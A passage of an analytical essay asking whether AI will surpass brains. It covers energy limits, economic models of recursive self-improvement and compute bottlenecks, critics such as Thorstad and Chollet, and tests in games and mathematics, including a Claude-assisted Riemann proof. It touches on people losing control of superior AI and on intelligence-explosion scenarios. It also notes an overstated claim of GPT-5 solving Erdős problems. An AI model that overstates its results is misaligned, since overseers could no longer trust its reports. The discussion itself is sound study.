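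The ceiling applies only to chips that discard information. An AND gate, for example, outputs 1 only if both its inputs are 1, so a 0 could have come from any of three input pairs. *Energy-Efficient Algorithms* (2016) explains that the only way around the Landauer limit is reversible computation, in which one can always reconstruct the inputs from the outputs. Such circuits would have no minimum heat output per step, but nobody has built a competitive processor from them. They may never become practical, but premise 3 does not depend on them.

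### Would competition favour brain-like hardware?

If brains are so efficient, competition over energy might favor machines that work more like them. Neuromorphic chips imitate brains by placing memory beside the circuits that use it and by using artificial neurons that draw little power until they have a signal to send. IBM's TrueNorth chip has a million such neurons and runs on about 70 milliwatts.

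At that rate, 86 billion neurons would need about 6 kilowatts, 300 times what the brain uses, and TrueNorth's neurons are much simpler than real ones. Neuromorphic chips do beat ordinary processors on some tasks, and they suit devices such as implants that must run on very little power, but they have not replaced ordinary chips for large models. Hinton attributes this partly to training. Backpropagation, the standard method, works out how much each weight contributed to an error, and it scales much better than any method yet found for analog hardware, whose exact behaviour nobody knows.

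The forum essay *Is the mind a program?* connects the brain's efficiency to its mortality. Keeping software separate from hardware uses energy, and natural selection never favored separating them. Each new mechanism in the brain reused whatever was already there. The resulting mix of software and hardware may help explain why brains are so efficient, and it is also why nobody can copy them.

Whether the efficiency of mortal machines makes up for the loss of copying depends on how many machines are needed. Suppose, using invented numbers, that training a digital model takes 20 gigawatt-hours and each copy uses 100 megawatt-hours over its lifetime. Ten thousand copies then use 1,020 gigawatt-hours, including training. If a mortal machine is a hundred times more efficient at both learning and running, it uses only 1 megawatt-hour to run, but each machine must learn separately, which takes 200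 megawatt-hours. Ten thousand of them use 2,010 gigawatt-hours, almost twice as much as the digital copies. Mortal machines would use less energy in this example if teaching each one took less than about 100 megawatt-hours. As the number of machines grows, the training energy per digital copy falls, while the teaching energy per mortal machine stays the same.

Energy has also been a small part of what AI hardware costs. According to Ho and colleagues, an H100 cost $30,000 in 2023 and would use about $3,000 of electricity in five years. At those prices, a buyer would have little reason to give up copying to save on electricity. The pressure to use energy efficiently is stronger where the power supply is fixed, because a site that cannot get more megawatts can only grow by doing more with each one.

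That pressure is already changing the design of digital chips. *Rethinking Heterogeneous System Disaggregation for Subquadratic Attention* concludes that, when generating text, a watt spent on reading memory produces more tokens than a watt spent on arithmetic. Cerebras and some of its competitors have moved memory closer to the processors, an arrangement also found in the brain, and can still copy a model exactly. Competition for energy may well produce machines laid out more like brains. They would still be made of silicon, so the claim that the leading edge becomes non-biological would hold.

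### Does intelligence depend on living matter?

The philosopher Paul Thagard goes further, arguing that information processing depends on the material that does it, because it needs energy and the amount varies with the material. Many arguments for substrate independence, the idea that the same mind could run on any suitable hardware, rely on Alan Turing's theory of computation. Thagard objects that Turing's imaginary machine has unlimited time and needs no power. Speed matters for real animals, since one that recognised predators correctly but too slowly would be eaten.

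Thagard is right that material affects energy use and speed, and the figures for brains and chips support this. Silicon probably uses more energy than a brain for the same work, but it sends signals much faster and allows exact copies. Premise 3 requires only that some other material can support equal or better performance at a price somebody will pay, and Thagard does not conclude that artificial intelligence is impossible. His objection is a stronger argument against transferring a particular person's mind to a computer, since the machine would have to reproduce the workings of that person's brain and not just its results.

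Digital computers also have trouble simulating chaotic systems, as the science writer Roger Highfield (2026) explains in *Digital machines can't even simulate simple chaos faithfully*. They store numbers with a limited number of digits, and in a chaotic system a tiny error soon grows until it dominates the result. In one simple example, a number between 0 and 1 is repeatedly doubled, and whatever stands before the decimal point is dropped each time. Almost every starting number gives an irregular sequence that never ends. But an ordinary computer stores about 53 binary digits and loses one with each doubling, so after about 53 rounds its sequence usually reaches zero and stays there. If brains are analog and chaotic, a digital machine may be unable to simulate them accurately.

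This does not stop a machine from matching a brain's abilities, because it does not have to reproduce the exact course of one brain's activity. The weather is also chaotic, yet computers forecast it usefully for several days without following every gust. Brains are also noisy, so the same person does not solve the same problem in exactly the same way twice, and there is no single correct course for a machine to reproduce.

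Highfield is mostly concerned with consciousness, and so are the best-known arguments that minds depend on life. The neuroscientist Anil Seth thinks consciousness may depend on being a living body that has to keep itself alive. Highfield reports that Seth also warns against "digital pareidolia", the habit of seeing minds in machines as people see faces in clouds. Peter Godfrey-Smith, whose account of evolution Boudry and Friederich use, argues in *Mind, Matter, and Metabolism* that philosophers have neglected the role of life in the mind-body problem. He thinks it was a mistake to stop using life to explain the mind once biologists could explain what living things do without a special life force. In his view, the chemistry by which cells maintain themselves may be part of what makes experience possible.

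Hinton, by contrast, told Big Technology's *Nobel Prize Winner Geoffrey Hinton on AI* that today's models are conscious, and pointed out that researchers describe some of them as "aware" that they are being tested. Critics reply that a system can detect a test without experiencing anything. This is a good reply because "aware" can mean either detecting something or feeling it, and the researchers' observations show only detection.

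None of these positions settles what machines can do. If Seth and Godfrey-Smith are right, a machine might design better chips than any engineer and feel nothing. It would still surpass people in ability and could take over their work, and they could lose control of it. But if such machines replaced people altogether, the outcome would be much worse, because it would be the advanced civilisation Bostrom describes, with nobody in it whose welfare matters.

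The two issues would be connected if some ability required consciousness. Thagard suggests that imagery, emotion and conscious experience contribute a great deal to human thought, and that AI will have to reproduce those contributions or find ways around them. For this to become an objection to premise 3, someone would have to name a task that no unconscious system can do and show that machines keep failing at it. Playing chess and holding a conversation once seemed to be such tasks, but machines now do both.

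## Economic models: when self-improvement accelerates and when it fades

Physical limits allow machines to go well beyond the brain, but they do not determine how fast machines will do so. Good's argument for an intelligence explosion left open whether each improvement makes the next one harder to find. Economists have since modeled this question, and their models show what we would have to measure to answer it.

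### The proportionality thesis

The philosopher David Chalmers reconstructed Good's argument in *The Singularity* (2010). Suppose an AI is slightly more intelligent than its human designers. It designs a successor that exceeds it by at least the same margin, and the successor does the same. After enough rounds, some system is as far above the most intelligent human as that human is above a mouse. Every round relies on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems.

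The thesis could fail because intelligence has an upper limit, because more intelligent systems are not always better designers, or because returns diminish. In Chalmers's example of diminishing returns, a 10% increase in intelligence leads to only a 5% increase in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. The improvements never stop, but together they add only about 21% to the starting level. If every generation gained 10% instead, the 49th would be more than 100 times as intelligent as the starting system.

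These percentages assume that we can put intelligence on a single scale, which many people doubt. Chalmers replies that the argument requires only one skill, such as programming, that systems can use to build successors better at it, and other skills that rise along with it. Whether a given skill rises has to be judged case by case, and he finds it more plausible for the ability to do science than for the ability to be happy.

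Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, treated the same assumption as a question about investment, asking how much an AI gains when it uses its thinking to improve its own thinking. He compared this with the first human-made nuclear chain reaction, in Chicago in 1942. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons that may split more atoms. The reaction dies out if each neutron leads on average to fewer than one new neutron, and grows if it leads to more than one. In Chicago the average was 1.0006, and the reaction doubled every two minutes.

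The reaction grew that slowly only because some of the neutrons were delayed. If the immediate neutrons alone had reached a multiplication factor of 1.0006, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second. Similarly, an AI system that must wait for new chip factories will improve far more slowly than one that can rewrite its software.

Yudkowsky described three possible outcomes:

- In an "intelligence fizzle", each gain in ability takes exponentially more computing power, and self-improvement soon stops being worthwhile.
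- In an "intelligence combustion", AI gradually speeds up the growth of the whole economy, and no single system does more than a small part of the work.
- In an "intelligence explosion", one system improves itself much faster than the world around it can respond.

He considered an explosion plausible partly because of human evolution. The step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so better brains apparently did not become exponentially harder to find. Brain size increased faster in later hominins, which fits this, but the rate also depended on how useful a bigger brain was and how well a species could feed one. The fossils are therefore weak evidence of how hard the improvements were to find, and weaker evidence of how hard they would be for engineers to find.

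### A model of research on software

The economist Charles Jones published a model of innovation in 1995 that researchers now apply to AI. Let $A$ be the efficiency of AI software, so that if $A$ doubles, a laboratory needs half as much computing power for the same result. Let $L$ be the amount of research labour. The growth rate of efficiency is then

$$\frac{\dot A}{A}=c\,L^{\lambda}A^{-\beta},$$

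where $c$ is a constant. The exponent $\lambda$ describes how well researchers work in parallel. If $\lambda=1$, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast, and if they duplicate each other's work, $\lambda$ is smaller. The exponent $\beta$ describes how much harder improvements become as the software gets better.

As long as people do the research, $L$ grows only when laboratories hire. Once AI does all of it, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers each time efficiency doubles, so $L$ grows in step with $A$. The growth rate of $A$ is then proportional to $A^{\lambda-\beta}$, which rises as $A$ grows if $\lambda$ is larger than $\beta$, that is, if the returns to research, $r=\lambda/\beta$, exceed 1. Here $r$ is roughly the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research input doubles.

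If $\lambda=1$ and $\beta=0.8$, $r$ is 1.25. Each doubling of efficiency then takes $2^{0.8}$, or 1.74, times as much work as the one before, but there are twice as many researchers, so it takes 0.87 times as long. If $\beta$ is 1.2 instead, $r$ is 0.83. Each doubling then takes 2.30 times as much work and, with twice the researchers, 1.15 times as long. The table shows the effect on a process whose first doubling takes six months.

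| | $\beta=0.8$ | $\beta=1$ | $\beta=1.2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| First doubling | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months |
| First ten doublings together | 35 months | 60 months | 10 years |
| Next ten doublings together | 9 months | 60 months | 40 years |

Improvements get harder to find in all three columns. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) makes the same general point, that progress can speed up in calendar time while each further improvement takes more work, provided that the capacity for work grows faster than the work required. To show that self-improvement will fade, one must therefore show how quickly improvements get harder, not just that they do.

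Software also keeps improving as self-improvement fades. With $\beta=1.2$, it still becomes about a thousand times more efficient in the first ten years, whereas in Chalmers's example of diminishing returns, intelligence never rises more than 21%. Machines could therefore surpass brains even if $r$ is below 1. The value of $r$ matters more for how much time people would have to notice what was happening and respond.

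Small differences in how much AI researchers duplicate each other's work can also decide whether progress speeds up or slows down. If $\beta$ is 0.8 and duplication reduces $\lambda$ to 0.7, doubling the number of researchers makes research only 1.62 times as fast. The next doubling requires research to be 1.74 times as fast, so progress slows down. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* cites a July 2026 report by the economist Phil Trammell, who argues that limits on parallel work could delay a singularity even after AI has taken over research.

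### Why nothing reaches infinity

With $\beta=0.8$, all the doublings together take $1/(1-0.87)$, or about 7.7, times as long as the first. If the first takes six months, efficiency becomes infinite after 46 months. In 1985 the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff described a more extreme version, which Chalmers calls the speed explosion. Suppose computing speed doubles every two years of the designers' working time, and the designers are programs running on those computers. The first doubling takes two years, the next takes one, the next takes six months, and all the doublings fit into four years. In the growth model this is the case $\beta=0$, in which improvements never get harder.

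No real process can do this, because the model sets no minimum time for a doubling. With $\beta=0.8$, the 51st doubling would take about four hours, including any training and testing. By then the software would need only about a quadrillionth of the computing power it needed at the start. Every task takes some minimum amount of computation, and as software approaches that minimum, $\beta$ has to rise until progress stops.

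The minimum may still be a long way off. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, assume that when AI first automates AI research completely, software could still become between a million and ten quadrillion times more efficient, or 20 to 53 doublings. If $r$ stayed at 1.25 right up to the limit, this uncertainty would change the date at which progress stops by less than three months, but the final efficiency by a factor of ten billion. The equations break down near the limit, but most of the acceleration happens before that, so the infinity in them is a poor reason to dismiss them.

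### Estimates of the returns to research

Under steady growth, $r$ is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort, so in principle two trends are enough to estimate it. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, collected evidence on efficiency growth. The computing power needed to train an image classifier to a fixed standard fell by a factor of 44 between 2012 and 2019, so efficiency doubled every 16 months. For language models, Epoch AI estimated a doubling time of about 8 months between 2012 and 2023, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. This estimate leaves out improvements that developers make after the main training. An informal estimate based on the price of running language models gave 3.6 months, but it also reflects cheaper hardware and lower profit margins. Eth and Davidson settled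 on a doubling time of about 6 months.

They compared this with the growing number of human researchers and concluded that efficiency probably grows faster than the effort behind it, which would put $r$ above 1. But they also found that, among algorithms of all kinds, close to half of the families had hardly improved in several decades. AI could reach a similar state if its present methods run out of easy gains.

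Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, list several newer estimates of efficiency growth. The lowest is 1.5 times a year, for the main training of small models. A 2024 estimate for language models is 3 times a year, and a 2026 estimate that covers every stage of development is 10 times. They also report that staff numbers at leading laboratories grew two to three times a year. Combining these figures gives very different values of $r$:

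| Growth of efficiency per year | $r$ if research effort doubles each year | $r$ if research effort triples each year |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 3 times | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| 10 times | 3.3 | 2.1 |

Staff numbers are also an imperfect measure of research effort. They include sales and operations staff and leave out the computing power used for experiments, which has grown about as fast. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, find a substantial probability that $r$ exceeds 1 for image recognition, language models and systems that learn by trial and error. But they consider the data weak and the models a poor fit, and they call for experiments rather than more estimates from past trends.

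Davidson and Houlden accounted for uncertainty by drawing each unknown number many times from a range they thought plausible. In about 60% of the draws, progress accelerated after AI took over the research. There was also about a 60% chance that at least three years of progress at today's pace would happen within one year, and about a 20% chance that at least ten years' would. These rapid gains do not depend only on $r$, because Davidson and Houlden assume automation initially speeds up software progress by 2 to 32 times. A large enough initial jump would fit three years of progress into one even if progress then slowed.

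A commenter on the LessWrong version of *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* objected that some of the inputs were guesses by five laboratory employees, and worried that readers would mistake a formal presentation for evidence. This is a fair criticism of the exact percentages, but the calculation still shows that existing measurements are compatible with both a very fast takeoff and a disappointing one.

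### Computing power as a bottleneck

The growth model so far has only one input, labour. AI researchers also need computing power to test their ideas, and copying the researchers does not produce more chips. How much this matters depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace the other. If the elasticity is 2, for example, and researchers become 1% more expensive relative to chips, a laboratory will use about 2% more computing power per researcher. Economists call inputs substitutes if the elasticity is above 1 and complements if it is below 1.

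Suppose that labour and compute have equal shares and an elasticity of 0.5, which makes them strong complements. If we set today's amounts of both to 1 and keep compute fixed, the rate of progress is

$$\frac{1}{0.5+0.5/L}.$$

With unlimited labour, the second term in the denominator disappears and the rate is 2. A million brilliant researchers would only double the pace, because they would all be waiting for the same experiments.

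The Cobb-Douglas model is the case between complements and substitutes, with an elasticity of exactly 1. Each input is raised to a power, which is its weight. With illustrative weights of 0.55 for labour and 0.45 for compute, ten times the labour gives $10^{0.55}$, or about 3.5, times the progress with compute unchanged. The table adds a case in which the inputs are strong substitutes.

| How labour and compute combine | Progress with 10 times the labour | Progress with 1,000 times the labour |
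|---|---|---|
| Strong complements (elasticity 0.5) | 1.8 times | 2.0 times |
| Cobb-Douglas (labour weight 0.55) | 3.5 times | 45 times |
| Strong substitutes (elasticity 2.58) | 4.6 times | 330 times |

Fixing the amount of compute can also change the condition for acceleration, as Whitfill and Wu (2025) show in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* If labour and compute are substitutes, the condition is still $\lambda>\beta$. In the Cobb-Douglas case, labour's weight times $\lambda$ must exceed $\beta$. With a weight of 0.55, the process with $\beta=0.8$ no longer accelerates, and each doubling takes 1.19 times as long as the last. If labour and compute are complements, progress accelerates only if $\beta$ is negative, meaning that improvements get easier as software gets better. Whitfill and Wu find this implausible, since a constant number of human researchers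 could then also produce an explosion.

They estimated the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour from data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages in that time, and they measured how much more of it the laboratories used per employee in response. The estimate was 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34, so compute and labour looked like strong substitutes.

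Useful experiments may have to grow as the best AI systems do, so Whitfill and Wu also tried a model that measures compute by how many experiments near the size of its best system a laboratory can run. With this measure, the elasticity was −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. A negative elasticity is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

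Both estimates come from only 27 observations, each covering one firm in one year. Whitfill and Wu also lacked research compute figures for most firms, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, a ratio taken from a press report about OpenAI in 2024. Epoch AI later estimated that about 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute that year went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. The definitions may differ, but a gap this large makes the assumption hard to trust. The assumption matters most for the second model, because it determines that model's central quantity, the number of large experiments a firm can run. The first estimate is also uncertain, since calculating compute prices another way lowered it to 0.89, which would make the inputs mild complements.

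The dispute is therefore about how much researchers can learn from small experiments. Eth and Davidson point out that better algorithms reduce the computing power needed for experiments and training, so AI researchers could run more of them on the same chips. But Whitfill and Wu note that if an algorithm makes every run ten times more efficient, the best system also becomes, in effect, ten times larger, and testing an idea near that size takes the same share of the chips as before. More efficient algorithms help only if results from small models continue to hold for large ones. A very capable AI might be better than people at predicting when they will, but nobody has measured whether it would be.

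Human labour could be a bottleneck too. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates two ways AI progress can help research. Greater efficiency lets the same chips do more AI research, while greater capability shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do. Its model treats the tasks as complements, so extra copies of an AI are of limited use while people must still do some of the work. If a project has ten equally long stages and AI completes nine of them instantly, the project still takes a tenth of its original time, however many copies are available. The model leaves out the compute needed for training and experiments, which could slow progress further.

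All these limits apply most strictly when the stock of chips is fixed, but the world's AI computing capacity grows about 3.3 times a year, according to an Epoch AI estimate cited by Cunningham and colleagues. Better AI also earns money that pays for more chips and data. This second loop is slower because it depends on customers, factories and power companies, but it could continue after a lack of compute had limited the software loop.

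### Is the feedback strong enough to sustain itself?

Tom Cunningham is an economist at METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. He and his colleagues use the term self-sustaining acceleration for progress that speeds up without any growth in outside inputs such as human labour or training compute. In their model, this happens if

$$r\times\varepsilon\times 6.5>1.$$

Here 6.5 is the number of points a model gains on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many tests into one score, when software efficiency rises by a factor of about 2.7. The estimate comes from the scores of models trained with different amounts of compute. This assumes that better algorithms help as much as more compute does. The unknown $\varepsilon$ is the proportional increase in research effort that one extra point brings.

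They take $r$ to be about 1, because efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. The condition then requires $\varepsilon$ to be at least 0.15, so each point has to make research about 15% more productive. For example, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching to Opus 4.8 made its research 15% more productive.

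To estimate the actual figure, they compare Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025 and scores 16 points lower. At that time, studies did not clearly show that AI made engineers faster. In a more recent survey, Anthropic's engineers said that it made them about four times as productive. If that whole gain is real, productivity rose by 9% per point, which is below the 15% threshold. To reach the threshold, the engineers would have had to become more than nine times as productive.

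Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is probably too high, since the engineers were judging their own productivity, and total research output rises less than productivity on individual tasks. That would put the real return further below the threshold. They also think the return is rising, which the average over 16 points could obscure. If the whole gain had come in the last eight, the recent return would be about 19% per point. METR has also measured faster AI progress in recent years, though researchers dispute how much of the speedup was caused by AI itself.

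The threshold is as uncertain as the return. If efficiency grows tenfold a year while research inputs triple, $r$ is 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7%, so a return of 9% would already be enough. If efficiency grows only 1.5-fold a year, the threshold is about 42%. The calculation is therefore weak evidence that the loop does not yet sustain itself. It is mainly useful for identifying figures that AI companies could publish, such as how they divide research spending between staff, experiments and running their own models.

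Acceleration could also be temporary. Suppose a training process has two halves that use equal amounts of compute, and AI is good at improving only one of them. Making that half ten times more efficient makes the whole process 1.8 times more efficient. Even if that half needed no compute at all, the whole process would only be twice as efficient. Cunningham and colleagues expect temporary acceleration of this kind, because AI is likely to help most where a computer can check the result with little computation. Some parts also have little room to improve. For example, a program that uses half of a chip's theoretical speed can only become twice as fast on the same chip.

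Another possibility is that AI gets better at optimising AI without getting much better at anything else, so that Chalmers's self-improving skill does not improve other skills. Mathematics and programming might then advance rapidly while messier work progressed slowly, perhaps because such work depends on data that are hard to collect. Machines could then surpass people at AI research while people still did most jobs.

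### Thorstad: ideas, bottlenecks and measures

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad argues against the hypothesis that the general intelligence of AI systems will grow through recursive self-improvement, that this growth will accelerate, and that the acceleration will cause a break in human history. He considers this an extraordinary claim that needs much stronger evidence than its defenders have offered. Even if he is right, machines could still surpass brains gradually, or through ordinary research by people.

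One of his main objections is that good ideas become harder to find. The best-known evidence comes from the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, who reported in 2020 that doubling the number of transistors on a chip took about 18 times as much research effort as in the early 1970s. But between 1971 and 2014, the number of transistors doubled about 21 times, while research effort doubled just over four times. Each doubling of effort therefore brought about five doublings of transistors, so $r$ was about 5. If those chips had been doing the research themselves, and nothing else had held them back, progress would have accelerated.

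This reply shows that acceleration is possible even if ideas get harder to find, but not that AI software is like chips. Recent evidence on AI agents gives less support to an explosion. METR had agents speed up the training of a small language model, and Cunningham and colleagues report that the agents found cheap improvements at first but nearly stopped making progress after a few thousand dollars' worth of computing. Human researchers' returns fell much more slowly. The main result for the agents comes from a single run, and better agents may keep making progress for longer, but $r$ for AI researchers could clearly be lower than $r$ for people.

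Thorstad also argues that a process cannot go much faster than its slowest necessary part. The compute bottleneck is the most developed version of this objection, and there is historical evidence for it. Many algorithmic advances in AI have helped large models much more than small ones. In an extreme case that Cunningham and colleagues consider, capability is

$$C=\min(A,T)\times T,$$

where $T$ is training compute. If $T$ stays at 100, capability can never exceed 10,000, however good the algorithms become. A software-only explosion would then stop until somebody built more data centres.

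They reply that researchers may have found algorithms for large models because they expected more compute every year. If compute stopped growing, researchers would have a reason to look for algorithms that suit smaller training runs, as university laboratories with little money already do. This is plausible, but the record cannot confirm it, because leading laboratories have never had to work for long with a fixed amount of compute.

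Another objection is that exponential growth in computing power has often produced only steady gains in performance, for example in chess ratings. Whether a gain looks steady or exponential depends partly on the scale. In chess, each extra 400 rating points multiplies the ratio of a player's expected score to a given opponent's by ten, so steady gains in rating are exponential gains in odds. The ECI also rises by roughly equal steps each time compute grows by the same factor, and Cunningham and colleagues' condition can still hold if each step raises research productivity enough. Logarithmic scores alone would not produce Yudkowsky's fizzle, because higher scores would also have to bring little extra research.

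### Chollet: intelligence depends on its surroundings

The AI researcher François Chollet objected to these models' idea of intelligence in his 2017 essay *The implausibility of intelligence explosion*. He argues that intelligence is situational, because a brain works only as part of a larger system that includes a body, an environment, other people and a culture. Most human problem-solving also relies on tools and knowledge from earlier generations. In his view, improving the brain alone would therefore achieve little, just as people with exceptionally high IQ scores rarely achieve exceptional things. No individual has designed a mind more intelligent than their own, and Chollet expects that if anything does, it will be a whole civilisation.

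Yudkowsky answered that chimpanzees and humans live in the same world, but only humans can build rockets because of a difference in brains. Culture is part of the explanation, but chimpanzees raised among people do not acquire human culture, so the brain must also matter a great deal. AI systems also have access to much of the culture that Chollet describes, because their training data contain a large share of what people have written.

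Chollet's objection is stronger against a lone machine than against an AI company. The company already has chips, data, earlier code and thousands of running AI models, and the growth model describes the progress of this whole system. AI research also takes place mostly on computers, so an AI system that does it needs less contact with the physical world than a biologist or a builder does. The objection is stronger for skills outside computing, where a system may have to wait for a patient to recover or a crop to grow before it learns whether its idea was good.

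Chollet also points to science as a self-improving system that has not exploded. Discoveries lead to better instruments and methods, yet he judges that progress has been roughly linear while the number of scientists and their spending have grown exponentially. We would expect this from the growth model while people do the research, because a discovery in physics doesn't produce twice as many physicists, so $L$ does not grow in step with $A$. Automating AI research would link the two, since a more efficient program lets the same chips run more researchers. Chollet's example shows how strong diminishing returns can be in science as a whole, but not what happens when a field's discoveries increase its own workforce.

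## Controlled tests: machines against people, and systems that improve themselves

The growth models assume that AI systems can do research, and premise 3 assumes that machines can outperform brains. Researchers can test both assumptions by giving machines a task under fixed conditions and scoring the results. The meaning of a high score depends on which people the machine outperformed.

A machine may outperform a typical person, the best individual, or the best group, such as a laboratory or a profession that has worked on a problem for generations. Groups don't always beat individuals. In 1999 Garry Kasparov won an internet chess game against more than 50,000 people, who chose their moves by vote. But in research, people can divide the work and build on earlier results, so the best group is usually much harder to beat than any of its members. Machines can displace many workers without outperforming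 the best groups, but the most advanced intelligence becomes non-biological only when machines outperform those groups.

### Learning an unfamiliar game

ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the non-profit ARC Prize Foundation, puts an AI agent into an unfamiliar game-like environment without instructions. The agent has to work out the rules and the goal by trying moves. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* reports that human testers solve essentially all of these environments. When ARC Prize released the benchmark in March 2026, it reported a best AI score of about 0.5%.

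In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9%. According to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*, it used moves more efficiently than the human baseline on 96% of the levels and took an average of 51.7% fewer actions per level than human solvers. But the same model scored 62.7% on ARC Prize's standard version of the test.

Astra got the higher score in a set-up that let it keep its reasoning from one move to the next. The lower score came from the standard version, which deletes that reasoning after every move so that ARC Prize can compare models from different companies on equal terms. The lower score is therefore better for comparing Astra with its rivals, but the higher score seems fairer for comparing it with people, since human testers also remember what they have just tried.

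Either way, the comparison is with typical testers, so it doesn't measure how Astra would do against the best human players. ARC Prize also cautions that its environments are closed and follow fixed rules, unlike most of the world, and that a perfect score would not prove general intelligence.

### Mathematics and the Riemann hypothesis

Mathematics allows harder comparisons between machines and people. Dong-Ilbo's *AI, 수학 '100년 난제' 해법 제시… 연구 조력자서 탐구자 진화* (2025) ("AI offers solutions to 'century-old' maths problems") reports that Google DeepMind's model Gemini Deep Think solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. That was enough for a gold medal, although a few students solved all six. The result placed the model among the best individuals of that age at the time. Testing whether a machine is ahead of mathematicians as a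 group requires open problems, because contest problems already have solutions.

When mathematicians checked early claims that AI had solved open problems, they found that it had done less than claimed. Paul Erdős left more than 1,000 problems, many of them still unsolved. In a paper OpenAI published on 20 November 2025, its researchers credited GPT-5 with solving ten of them. Spektrum's *KI-Beweis* (2025) reports that the model had instead searched the internet and found proposed solutions that nobody had paid attention to.

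Ten days later the company Harmonic announced that its system Aristotle had proved Erdős problem 124 in six hours, and a proof checker confirmed the result. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that collects the problems, pointed out that Aristotle had solved the easier of two versions. Terence Tao, a Fields Medal winner, explained that this version was easy because Erdős had left out an important condition in two of his three papers on the problem. Without that condition, the answer follows from a known theorem. Aristotle's proof therefore did not settle the question that Erdős had probably meant to ask.

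The Riemann hypothesis is a much stronger case. It concerns the zeta function, which for large enough $s$ is the sum

$$\zeta(s)=1+\frac{1}{2^s}+\frac{1}{3^s}+\frac{1}{4^s}+\dots$$

In 1859 Bernhard Riemann extended this function to complex numbers, which have a real and an imaginary part. The function equals zero at every negative even number. Riemann proposed that all its other zeros have a real part of exactly 1/2. If he was right, there is a strict limit on how irregularly the primes can be spread. There are 78,498 primes below one million, and the standard formula overestimates that count by about 130. The hypothesis implies that the error for primes below one million cannot exceed about 550, and that this limit grows only slightly faster than the square root of the number below which primes are counted.

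On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he found with the company's model Claude. Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) describes about six weeks of work in which he steered the search towards certain approaches and Claude proposed and developed the arguments. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes Alpöge's note on the proof, where he wrote that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line".

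The proof consisted of about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every logical step. The day after the release, the communities that maintain Lean and its library of checked mathematics, Mathlib, certified it. They had to rule out several ways in which a checked proof can mislead:

- The proof might establish an easier statement, as Aristotle's did. Two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's statement was identical to the definition of the Riemann hypothesis already in Mathlib.
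- It might rely on an extra assumption. unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) ("Lean community certifies proof of the Riemann hypothesis") reports that Andrew Sutherland of MIT traced the five main theorems back to Lean's three standard axioms and nothing else.
- The checker might have a fault. Several separately written checkers accepted the proof, and for two of them there are formal proofs that they cannot accept an incorrect one.
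- The files might contain code that interferes with the checking, so the communities ran the checks on an exported copy that could not execute anything.

The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a solution, still listed the problem as unsolved on 22 November. Its rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance among mathematicians. According to IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the institute's president, Martin Bridson, said the rules predate AI and the institute had not decided whether to award the prize. The proof also covers a generalised version of the hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, but not every generalisation that mathematicians have proposed.

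There is little reason to doubt that the proof is correct, but the Oxford mathematician James Maynard noted that nobody fully understands it yet, and Alpöge says that he does not either. That may soon change. thezvi, a blogger who covers AI, reports that Anthropic has used Claude to shorten the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000, which a group of specialists could work through.

Judged against organised groups, this is the best result any machine has achieved, because generations of mathematicians had tried and failed. But it came from a partnership, and Alpöge's choice of approach may have been essential. It is also a single success, and we don't know how many equally hard problems Claude has tried and failed to solve. Mathematics also suits machines unusually well, because a computer can reject a wrong step at once, so a system can make an enormous number of wrong attempts and still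 succeed.

### Research without an answer key

In most research, no program can check whether the answer is right. Kirgis and colleagues tested AI agents on such work in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026). They gave agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished machine learning papers, so the agents could not just remember the results. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and got a similar outcome.

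The agents managed the engineering, so they probably fell short in deciding what to test or in interpreting their results. But the study covered only two projects, and the judges had already answered the questions themselves, which may have made them less open to a different approach. Both models are also older than GPT-6 Astra. The study is a good reason not to infer research ability from programming ability, but it is weak evidence about what the newest models can do.

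Riemann had set the goal with his hypothesis in 1859, and Claude and Alpöge could use Lean to check whether they had reached it. The agents in the two machine-learning projects, by contrast, had to decide for themselves when a result was good enough to report.

### Programs that redesign programs

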